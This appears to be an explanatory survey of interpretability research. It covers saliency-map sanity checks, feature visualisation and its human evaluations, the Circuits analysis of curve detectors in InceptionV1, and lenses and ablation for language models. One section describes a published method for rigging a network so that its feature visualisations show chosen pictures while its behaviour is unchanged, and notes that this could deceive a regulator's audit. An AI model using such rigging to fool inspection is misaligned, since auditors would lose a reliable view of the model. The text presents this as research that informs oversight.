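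Adebayo and colleagues found that the failed maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing program that uses no training or neural network. An analysis of a network with one filter suggests why. Take a row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and a filter that doubles each pixel and subtracts the next one. The result is positive except where the filter spans the step from 1 to 5, so the ReLU sets only that output to zero. If the network then adds up the outputs, the gradients for the four middle pixels are 1, −1, 2 and 1. These gradients change at the edge and are equal away from it. A random filter can produce the same effect, so a map can trace the outline of an object that the network has learned nothing about.

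Multiplying the gradient by the input also preserves the image in the map. The black background of a digit picture has a value of 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues likewise found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) that this multiplication carries the input's patterns into the map and makes maps look similar regardless of the weights. They also ran the checks on text classifiers, where the conclusions about images did not directly carry over.

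*When Explanations Lie* (2019) explains mathematically why some methods that modify the backward pass fail. Each step back through a layer multiplies by a matrix, and in several of these methods the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. Suppose each layer multiplies by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). After four layers, a map that starts from the first of two classes, (1, 0), becomes (41, 40), and one that starts from the second, (0, 1), becomes (40, 41). The two maps are almost identical, although they should explain different answers. Of the methods of this kind in the study, only DeepLIFT, which uses finite differences instead of gradients, avoided this convergence.

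### Disputes about the test

A map may also stay the same because the correct map stays the same. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network that responds to it at all may yield a map of the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that Adebayo and colleagues had therefore mixed up the effect of the method with the effect of the task. Photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, pose a similar problem because they often show one centred object.

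Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew where a correct map should point. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a second group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, whichever side it was on. They trained a network on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In their example maps, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked only the espresso and left the baboon dark for the trained network, but marked both photographs for an untrained one. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both methods again marked the right object for each network.

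This evidence suggests that guided backpropagation does depend on the network, and that its failure came partly from the choice of task. The evidence consists of example maps on specially designed tasks, so it doesn't show that the method works on ordinary photographs. Still, it removes the main reason for preferring the plain gradient.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the test to rank methods. One of the test's similarity measures, SSIM, includes the covariance between two maps, which is how much their values rise and fall together. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they score as very different, which the test counts as success. Gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so the gradient map may have scored well partly because it is noisy.

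They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake surface, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In a residual network, where connections skip over layers, Binder and colleagues found that the logits before and after randomising a layer remained correlated, so the map should stay partly the same too.

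Their own comparison used occlusion, in which a program blurs the regions that a map ranks highest and records how quickly the network's confidence in its answer falls. On this measure, guided backpropagation substantially outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. Occlusion has a weakness too, because partly blurred images are unlike the photographs the network learned from.

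None of these critics disputes that a useful map has to depend on the model. Failing the test is still informative if the network's output has really changed and the correct map should have changed with it. Passing shows much less, because noise also passes. The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image transformer, finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because low similarity rules out an edge detector but not a map that is wrong in some other way.

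### A network rigged to show the wrong picture

Feature visualisation went longer without a comparable check. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first asked whether someone could change a network's feature visualisations without changing its behaviour. For a neuron F in the last layer of InceptionV1, such as the one for the class "feather", they built a replacement, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows something else, such as a doughnut.

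The replacement relies on a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation. This is an easy distinction, because the optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. The classifier was right on 99.49% of the images they held back for testing. If D is the existing doughnut neuron and k is a very large number, the wiring amounts to

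B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For example, F could be 8, D could be 3 and k could be 1,000. On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F, which is 8. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, which is 3. The gradient then flows only through D, the doughnut neuron, so the program draws a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated this for every neuron in the last layer and shuffled the pictures among the classes. They also replaced D with a fixed filter containing an image of their choice, and the neurons' pictures turned into the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally made a mistake.

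A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that feature visualisation usually drives a channel far above any activation that photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value they had seen on photographs, and then override the channel's normal response. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made all 512 channels of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

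Both methods require access to the network's weights, and training is unlikely to produce such a circuit by accident. The methods matter most for audits, because a company could give a regulator a rigged model. A regulator who relied only on feature visualisation would then see whatever the company had chosen. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against using feature visualisation to audit a model that someone else trained.

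### What follows for an ordinary network

The rigged networks process photographs and synthetic pictures along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered InceptionV1 does the same. They made a picture for a class in the last layer, where each neuron's meaning is known. They then fed the picture back into the network and compared its activations in every earlier layer with those for photographs. On their similarity scale, 1 means that the picture is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of a different class are.

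The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthetic image of a cat produced activations about as different from those of real cat images as an image of a pizza or an aeroplane would. The score rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. The measurements support a somewhat narrower claim: a picture can strongly activate a class neuron through activity in earlier layers that is quite different from the activity natural images produce. Some difference is expected because these pictures have odd colours and repeated parts, but the mismatch extends to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The test covers only pictures for the last layer. It doesn't show that pictures for channels in the middle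 of the network are wrong, or that anything is hidden in an ordinary network.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what any method based on maximisation can guarantee. Suppose a perfect program finds the images that give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. A user who always guesses the midpoint of the values will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error, because for any network there is another with the same two extremes that behaves differently enough elsewhere to make the user's rule fail.

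A neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1 is enough to show the problem. Both of these functions are lowest at (0, 0), with a value of 0, and highest at (1, 1), with a value of 1:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

At (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The user cannot tell from the extremes alone whether the neuron is almost fully on or almost off. If the user already knows that the activation can change only slowly with the input, the extremes show which of the two is nearer.

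These worst-case results rule out a guarantee for an unknown network, but they do not measure how often the pictures mislead people about the networks that researchers actually train. They also cover only the extremes, without accompanying photographs or weights.

### Experiments with people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much the pictures help people predict a channel's response. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it as little as possible. They had to choose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. The reference images were either synthetic pictures, made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or photographs from the dataset.

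Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% (±4) of trials with synthetic pictures and 92% (±2) with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. On correct trials, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they were close to guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 72% of trials with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they were correct in about 65% of trials with synthetic pictures and 73% with photographs.

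The photographs were meant as a simple baseline. They had an advantage because the images people had to judge were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. They also made the task as easy as possible by using photographs from the two ends of the channel's range.

Supporters of feature visualisation could still claim that it isolates causes, which a search through photographs can't do. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and placed a grey or coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels over a different part of each. One square hid the part that mattered most to the channel's activation, and the other hid the part that mattered least. Participants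 had to choose which copy activated the channel more.

The study recruited 323 people online and analysed 50 in each of five conditions. People were right 67% of the time with synthetic pictures as references and 60% with no references. Photographs, photographs blurred except for the important patch, and a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures all gave 66% or 67%. Two of the researchers, who knew the task very well, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden scored 63%. The synthetic pictures therefore contained some causal information, but no more than a handful of photographs did. The task used a large square to hide part of the image, and finer changes might distinguish the methods better.

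Both studies used InceptionV1, and newer networks might have been easier to read, because larger models have more neurons to share the features among and models trained on more data make more human-like decisions. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph test on nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

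None of the eight other models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and synthetic pictures were always less helpful. The settings for making synthetic pictures had been developed largely on InceptionV1, which could have put the other models at a disadvantage, even though the researchers adjusted the most important settings. But photographs need no such settings, and scale did not improve people's results with them either.

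The scores depended heavily on the choice of extreme examples. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the most and least activating photographs with slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs dropped sharply. A label that fits a unit's strongest examples may therefore describe its usual behaviour poorly. The experiment also assumes that single units carry the features, so a model that represents features as directions across many neurons would score badly even if those directions were easy to interpret.

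### Tuned to look meaningful

An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems raises a more basic objection to the optimisation methods. The program adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and the researchers adjust the program, keeping the changes that make the pictures easier to understand. After enough rounds, the method is built to produce understandable pictures, so they can't serve as evidence that the network's features are understandable.

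The essay compares this with an experimenter who tries one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. Its main example is the restrictions that remove fine speckle. The speckle does activate the neurons, and nobody has conclusively ruled out that networks use such patterns in real photographs. If they do, the restrictions would leave only the part of the neuron's behavior that is easiest to understand.

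Researchers may also publish only the clearest pictures. Borowski and colleagues tested people on channels picked for their clear pictures and on random channels. People did slightly better on the picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selective publication therefore seems a smaller problem than the tuning of the method.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and Olah and his collaborators later recommended combining it with other methods, including examples from the dataset. On this view, a picture suggests a hypothesis, which the researcher checks against photographs and the weights connecting the neuron to others, and abandons if the checks fail. The previous section describes two such checks. In one, a photograph of a spoon supported the reading of a channel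 as a fur detector. In the other, pasting a baseball into a picture of a whale made the network classify it as a shark. For curve detectors, researchers later combined several kinds of evidence.

This is a reasonable defence of how the best work proceeds, but it relies on the checks rather than the pictures for proof. It also leaves open how much the pictures add, since photographs can generate hypotheses too and did so better in the experiments. When Zimmermann and colleagues showed people five photographs and four synthetic pictures together, accuracy was no higher than with photographs alone. The baseball example is perhaps a better argument for the pictures, because a researcher who looked only at photographs of sharks would have had little reason to try a baseball. Geirhos and colleagues take a compatible position, recommending feature visualisation for exploration rather than confirmation,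 and always alongside other methods. They add that an adversary can also manipulate the most strongly activating photographs.

### Cases with a known answer

An engineer can avoid much of this argument by first trying a tool where the right output is known, as with the espresso and baboon pairs, or where there is nothing to find, as with random weights or shuffled labels. Both kinds of test are worth using because they catch different faults. A map of pure noise passes the randomisation test but would fail on the pairs, where the correct map covers one photograph and leaves the other dark. An edge detector would fail both. Randomising weights needs no training, and the pairs needed only some further training of an existing small network.

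*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) turns this into a standing procedure for reading the neurons of a model that takes text prompts. Before interpreting a result, the researcher runs a fixed series of nine checks on the model and prompt set together. Two are null tests, which establish what the arithmetic or the sampling would produce on its own. If the profile fails either test, it should not be interpreted. The other seven checks have no pass mark. They measure how much the reading depends on factors such as the number of prompts, their length and the particular ones drawn, and the researcher reports them as limits on what the result can support. A pass applies only to that model and prompt set, so changing either requires repeating all nine checks.

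## How was a circuit worked out by hand in an image network?

In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers centred on OpenAI tried to explain an image classifier by reading its weights. Their project, Circuits, appeared as a series of short articles in *Distill* and dealt mostly with InceptionV1. They started with pictures of what neurons responded to. Once they had plausible descriptions of two connected neurons, they checked whether the weights between them fitted those descriptions.

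Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based the project on three claims:

- Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, and often to a single neuron.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these rigorously too.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

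They deliberately claimed more than they could prove, following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, counting each channel as one neuron, as the project does throughout. The researchers bet that a group could go through them one at a time. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the work into understanding every neuron correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. By then the team understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the first five layers. A few of these neurons got whole articles, but many got only a few minutes' attention. The team also sorted neurons into families, some of which it regarded only as conveniences.

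### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Many researchers doubted that neurons respond to meaningful properties, and suspected that apparent object detectors were picking up texture instead. But almost everyone accepted that the first layer of an image network detects edges. The team chose curves as a test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw. It studied ten neurons in the layer mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most to curves at a different orientation.

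Feature visualisation produced curves for these neurons every time, even with the diversity term. Olah and colleagues took this as evidence that curves cause the neurons to activate, but these images show only what activates a neuron most strongly.

The team therefore sampled photographs from the whole range of one neuron, number 379, which was active in about 11% of cases. The photographs that activated it most contained curves like the one in its picture. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. When the neuron's total before its ReLU was near zero, the photographs mostly contained straight lines or no arcs. The most negative totals came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the orientation that activated the neuron most.

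Many of the photographs that activated neuron 379 most strongly showed clocks, so someone looking only at the photographs could have mistaken it for a clock detector. To find out which part of each photograph mattered, the team multiplied every activation in the previous layer by its weight to the neuron. The large contributions came from the curves. This method doesn't need the linear approximation that makes other attributions unreliable, because the neuron's total before the ReLU is a weighted sum of those activations.

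Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. Images that strongly activated the neuron were reliably curves. But strong activations were so rare that most curves in the dataset seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all.

A fairer measure of a neuron's typical role weights each activation by how often it occurs. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 in 10% of cases and 100 in 0.5% of cases has an average output of 0.6, of which the rare strong activations supply 0.5. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output. The remaining 45% is a lot for a curve detector. The team explained it as noise and labelling mistakes, because attribution revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. This may well be right,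 but the team used the neuron's own inputs to overrule the labels meant to test it.

Drawing the curves let the researchers control radius, orientation and colour. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced weaker responses, which grew as the corners were rounded, and a straight edge at the right angle produced a partial response. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

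Finally, the team rotated photographs that activated one neuron. As its activation faded, the next neuron in the family became active, as expected if all ten detect rotated versions of the same shape. The ten neurons cover the range of orientations unevenly, leaving two wide gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which the team called double curve detectors, partly fill these gaps. Each responds to curves at two very different orientations.

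### Reading the weights

All these tests examine only a neuron's inputs and output. The weights show how the network computes that output. The mixed3b curve neurons are in a part of the network that uses 5 by 5 convolutions, so each earlier neuron connects to each later one through 25 weights, one for each relative position. The researchers drew each set of 25 weights as a small grid.

The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve neurons. In the grid of weights connecting one of these to a mixed3b curve neuron of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The mixed3b neuron's total therefore rises with each piece of curve the earlier neuron detects along that path. Earlier neurons that respond to curves facing the opposite way have negative weights along the same path. If the path covers five positions, with weights of 1 for the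 matching neuron and −1 for the opposing neuron, a complete matching curve contributes 5, a short piece contributes 1, and an opposing curve contributes −5, which the ReLU turns into zero.

The team compared curve neurons with different orientations and found that the pattern of weights rotates with the curve. The project calls this equivariance, and *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) covers it in detail. Networks learn many transformed copies of one feature, connected by symmetric weights. This saves a lot of work, because explaining one curve neuron largely explains the other nine.

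The team traced the curve neurons' inputs back to the image. Edge filters in the first layers feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small curve detectors, and these feed the curve neurons in mixed3b. The next layer has neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and their connections to the curve neurons are what you would expect from what they respond to.

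A second circuit spans four layers and responds to dog heads. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and at each step the two inhibit each other. Later neurons combine them and respond to a head facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. If the two directions have separate pathways, damage to one pathway should affect only animals that face that way. Olah reported that removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

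### Rebuilding the curve detectors

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) put their understanding to a harder test by building curve detectors themselves. This followed the software practice of clean-room reimplementation, in which a programmer reproduces a program from a description of how it works, without copying its code. A small Python program set about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, from edge filters up to curves. It used the rules the team had worked out, without training or reference to the original values.

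The team then showed both networks the same drawn curves. The activations of the hand-built neurons approximated those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations. Anyone can run the hand-built network and compare it with the original, as they can with Omlin and Giles's automata.

The rebuilt network left out the parts of InceptionV1 that make its curve neurons robust to colour and texture. This omission matters least for plain drawings of curves. The researchers also could not explain many of the smaller weights leading to the original neurons. The rebuilt network shows that their rules are sufficient to detect curves, and so are more than a plausible interpretation of a picture. It cannot show that the original neurons do nothing else, because a copy without some rare second function would still match them on curves. Olah and colleagues accept that such a function could exist,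 but their tests suggest it would be rare or weak.

### Labelling and grouping weights

Researchers had often displayed the weights of the first layer, which connect directly to red, green and blue pixel values, but rarely those of later layers. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) identify three obstacles in *Visualizing Weights*: a weight is meaningless without knowing what the neurons at each end respond to, the important connection may run through several layers, and there are too many weights to look at.

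They address the first obstacle by labelling each neuron with its feature visualisation. They compare this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the engineer invents names for the values that the program stores. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input neuron and output neuron. Choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a two-dimensional grid of weights. The two neurons' feature visualisations appear beside the grid, so the reader can see what it connects. A row of these grids shows a neuron's strongest inputs.

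The array can also be split by position. For each position in the grid, the program makes one picture from the weights of all the input neurons. For one car neuron, these pictures show windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This gives a quick overview, but it works badly where the neuron responds to several different things in the same place, because they are blended into one picture.

Voss and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the number of weights, a method that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had applied to activations. One of their examples comes from *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), which examines fifteen neurons in the layer mixed3a that nobody on the project had expected to find. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other, as when a sharp object stands against a blurred background.

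A made-up neuron with four inputs and three positions shows how the method works:

| Input neuron | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture A | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Fine texture B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Smooth texture C | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smooth texture D | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The factorisation describes these twelve weights with two groups. The first contains A and B in the proportion 2:1 and has the spatial pattern (1, 0, −1). The second contains C and D in the same proportion and has the pattern (−1, 0, 1). Only the spatial patterns may contain negative numbers. If the proportions could also be negative, one group with A and B positive and C and D negative would fit the table perfectly, and the analyst would not see that there are two kinds of input.

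In InceptionV1, the strongest inputs to all the high-low frequency detectors fell into the same two groups. Pictures of one group showed fine patterns, and pictures of the other showed smooth ones. The researchers tested this interpretation with drawn patterns of different frequencies, and each group responded to its own range of frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. The detectors differ mainly in how the two groups are positioned.

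Grouping also has drawbacks. A group may mix unrelated neurons. The network applies its ReLU to individual neurons, not groups, which makes the later steps of the computation harder to follow. If each neuron has its own set of groups, the analyst must translate the groups back into neurons before connecting one explanation to the next.

Voss and colleagues open with a much simpler tool because, they write, interpretability methods often fail to catch on when they are hard to use. The tool reduces a neuron's input weights to three groups and displays them as the red, green and blue of a small image. Readers can learn little about the neuron's role from the image, but they can see at a glance whether the weights have spatial structure. With it, the team could quickly check that in some networks the weights of the last convolutional layers all form horizontal bands. They also released notebooks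 for TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main programming frameworks, so that readers could try the methods on a familiar model.

### Multiplying through several layers

The project used expanded weights to handle the remaining obstacle, connections that run through several layers. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B with a weight of 2, and B connects to neuron C with a weight of 3. The path from A to C then has an expanded weight of 2 × 3 = 6. If there are several paths, the program adds their products. In practice, it replaces every non-linear operation, such as a ReLU, with the closest linear one and computes a gradient through the layers between the two neurons. This gives the same result without requiring the user to know where the software stores the weights, which helps with an unfamiliar model.

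InceptionV1 often reduces a wide layer to a narrow one before a compute-heavy convolution. Neurons in the narrow layer tend to be polysemantic, so the researchers multiplied together the weights on either side of it to study how the wider layers connect. The 5 by 5 grids for curves show these "expanded weights", which leave out one ReLU.

Expanded weights can also reveal what several neurons detect together. One mixed3b neuron gets its strongest inputs from several neurons that each compare black and white with colour. Multiplying the weights back through one more layer shows that these inputs together detect an absence of colour at the centre.

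The method fails when the ReLUs do essential work. Take a simple boundary detector that should respond to any difference between its left and right inputs, whichever is larger:

output = ReLU(left − right) + ReLU(right − left)

With inputs of 3 on the left and 1 on the right, the first term is ReLU(2) = 2 and the second is ReLU(−2) = 0, so the output is 2. To calculate the expanded weights, the program drops both ReLUs:

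(left − right) + (right − left) = 0 × left + 0 × right

Both expanded weights are 0, so an analyst who relied on them would conclude that neither input affects the detector, even though the detector responds only to those two inputs.

Opposing effects also cancel in the expanded weights of InceptionV1. Neuron 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries between objects, partly because it has positive weights from two kinds of high-low frequency detectors, those that respond to fine detail on the left and those that respond to it on the right. A neuron in the layer before these detectors, which detects fine textures, excites one kind and inhibits the other at each position, so its two effects on neuron 345 cancel in the expanded weights.

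This error is hard to spot because the diagram just shows no connection. Voss and colleagues suggest computing the gradient for a particular input instead. With inputs of 3 and 1, only the first ReLU is active, so the gradient is 1 for the left input and −1 for the right. The sum 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) then gives the correct output of 2. With inputs of 1 and 3, the signs are reversed. Averaging the two gradients would bring back the zeros, so they recommend sorting the gradients from many examples into a few typical cases. Another option is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* treats positive and negative influences separately, which in this example would give each input a positive weight of 1 and a negative weight of 1 instead of a single zero.

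### What limited the method

Polysemantic neurons were the main obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, their one weight stands for 25 possible connections, which the analyst can't consider separately. Olah and colleagues found a case where the network itself seemed to create the problem. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by the pattern of windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. The researchers called this superposition and thought it freed neurons for more important tasks.

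Small weights caused a second difficulty. The researchers usually studied a neuron's largest weights and stopped when the rest became too numerous to inspect. Voss and colleagues did not know how much the small weights contributed to the computation, and suspected that polysemantic neurons might depend on them in subtle ways. They hoped that networks trained to have few non-zero weights would be easier to read. However, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* later found that circuits extracted from such networks can behave very differently from the full model on inputs only slightly unlike those used for the extraction, so a circuit that is easy to read may still describe the model poorly.

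The work was also slow. The team expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. It noted that pictures and photographs usually reveal a neuron's main function within seconds, and that its first impression of the curve neurons had been correct. But the long investigation made the evidence for these ten neurons convincing, and few of the other 10,000 were studied as closely.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, to the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. Gorton found curve features at several of the orientations for which the team had found no neuron. The network had represented these curves as directions across several neurons.

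The autoencoder also split one of the double curve detectors into two features for single curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was an error of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and the maximum activations of the two single features rose, which supports the suspicion. Gorton describes the work as an early report based on examples, so it doesn't establish how many of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons would separate this way.

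In the same study, Gorton used Lucent's PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 and compared its outputs with those of the original TensorFlow model. Small differences in one normalisation layer had changed the network's behaviour significantly. Without this check, Gorton would have studied a different network from the one whose curve neurons the Circuits team had described.

### Do other networks contain the same circuits?

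The value of so much work on one network depends on the third claim, universality. If it holds, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it for each new model. If it doesn't, they would have to start again with each model, which would be practical for only a few important ones.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues called their evidence that different networks learn the same features anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, and a few such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes rather than objects. Earlier studies had found correlated neurons in different networks, but correlation is weak evidence that two neurons detect the same feature. A neuron for fur and a neuron for dogs' bodies would be highly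 correlated on ordinary photographs. A convincing test would be to identify the same features in several layers of several networks and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives some evidence that different networks share a circuit as well as a feature. In AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, the detectors appeared at nearly the same relative depth, between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. The researchers also factorised the weights leading to these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network. In each, they found one group for fine patterns and one for smooth patterns, arranged on opposite sides. This evidence concerns only one family of neurons early in convolutional image classifiers.

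Olah put the claim much more strongly in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that different networks were "literally learning the same weights". The published comparisons don't support that claim in general. Olah gave a counterexample in his 2020 talk, where he said that some models, such as those trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games, mostly didn't seem to learn meaningful features like those in ImageNet classifiers. He listed the question of when such features form as an open problem.

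Brains are a more distant comparison, but neuroscientists had found cells that respond to curves before the Circuits project began. In *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex*, Citti and Liontou (2026) propose a geometric model in which these cells act as filters similar to the edge detectors in an image network's first layer. A shared response to curves makes universality more plausible, but it doesn't show that the brain combines its inputs as InceptionV1 does. Olah and colleagues thought it would be much stronger evidence if researchers first discovered a feature in an artificial network and biologists then found it in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

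Gorton's result complicates comparing networks one neuron at a time. Two networks could share a feature that is represented by a single neuron in one and a combination of neurons in the other. A researcher who compared only individual neurons would count this as a difference between the networks.

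## How were circuits found in language models?

The Circuits researchers labelled each neuron with a picture and then read the weights between neurons. Neither step carried over well to language models. Feature visualisation makes many small changes to an image, and every intermediate result is still an image. Text consists of separate tokens, so a program can only make small changes to the list of numbers that represents a token, and the new list usually corresponds to no word. Neurons in language models are also harder to label because many are polysemantic. The weights alone are less informative because an attention head connects whichever positions match in the current text, whereas a convolutional weight always connects the same relative positions.

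Researchers mostly studied whole attention heads and MLPs, and did so by running the model rather than analyzing its weights. They chose a task, recorded the model's activations on suitable prompts, changed some of those activations and measured how the output changed.

### Reading a running model

The easiest thing to read is an attention pattern, a table of the proportions each position takes from each earlier one. Barez and colleagues recount that many researchers drew such tables after transformers appeared, and that others soon disputed whether the tables explained anything. A pattern shows where a head reads, but not what it writes or whether a later layer uses that output. Heads also tend to put a lot of attention on the first token regardless of the text, so Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, leave that token out and rescale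 the rest.

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist published in 2020, reads the residual stream. It takes the conversion that turns the final stream into logits and applies it to the stream h after an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

LN is the model's final layer normalisation, and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. If the lens gives "John" the highest probability after layer 6 and "Mary" the highest after layer 10, the analyst knows to look for what changed the prediction in layers 7 to 10.

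The conversion was learned for the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published the tuned lens, which first passes h through a learned translation, Lh + b, with a separate matrix L and list b for each layer. Training adjusts L and b to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final ones, which requires no labeled data. Because the target is the final output, a tuned lens may learn to predict an answer that the model hasn't computed yet, skipping the intermediate steps an analyst wants to see. The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids this training. It decodes a state by how the output responds, on average, to small changes in that state.

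Trained lenses are also large. For a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, the translation matrix L has 16.8 million. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniLens, which restricts L to the identity matrix plus the product of two thin matrices. This takes about 528,000 numbers, and it allowed the team to train 482 lenses for a 70-billion-weight LLaMA model, covering the residual stream, attention and MLPs at every layer. The restricted lenses are somewhat less accurate, mostly early in the network. In GPT-2 small, the restricted lens gave the same most probable token as the full one 88.8% of the time at the last layer and 56.7% at the first.

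### Changing a running model

All these readings are correlational, so researchers also intervene, most simply by ablation. Setting a head's output to zero can do more damage than removing only the information it carries. If a head always outputs a number between 9 and 11, later layers may have learned to subtract 10, and a zero leaves them with −10. Wang, Variengien and colleagues got noisy results with zeros in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), so they replaced each output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what is lost.

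Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt. Take this clean prompt, whose natural next word is "Mary":

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

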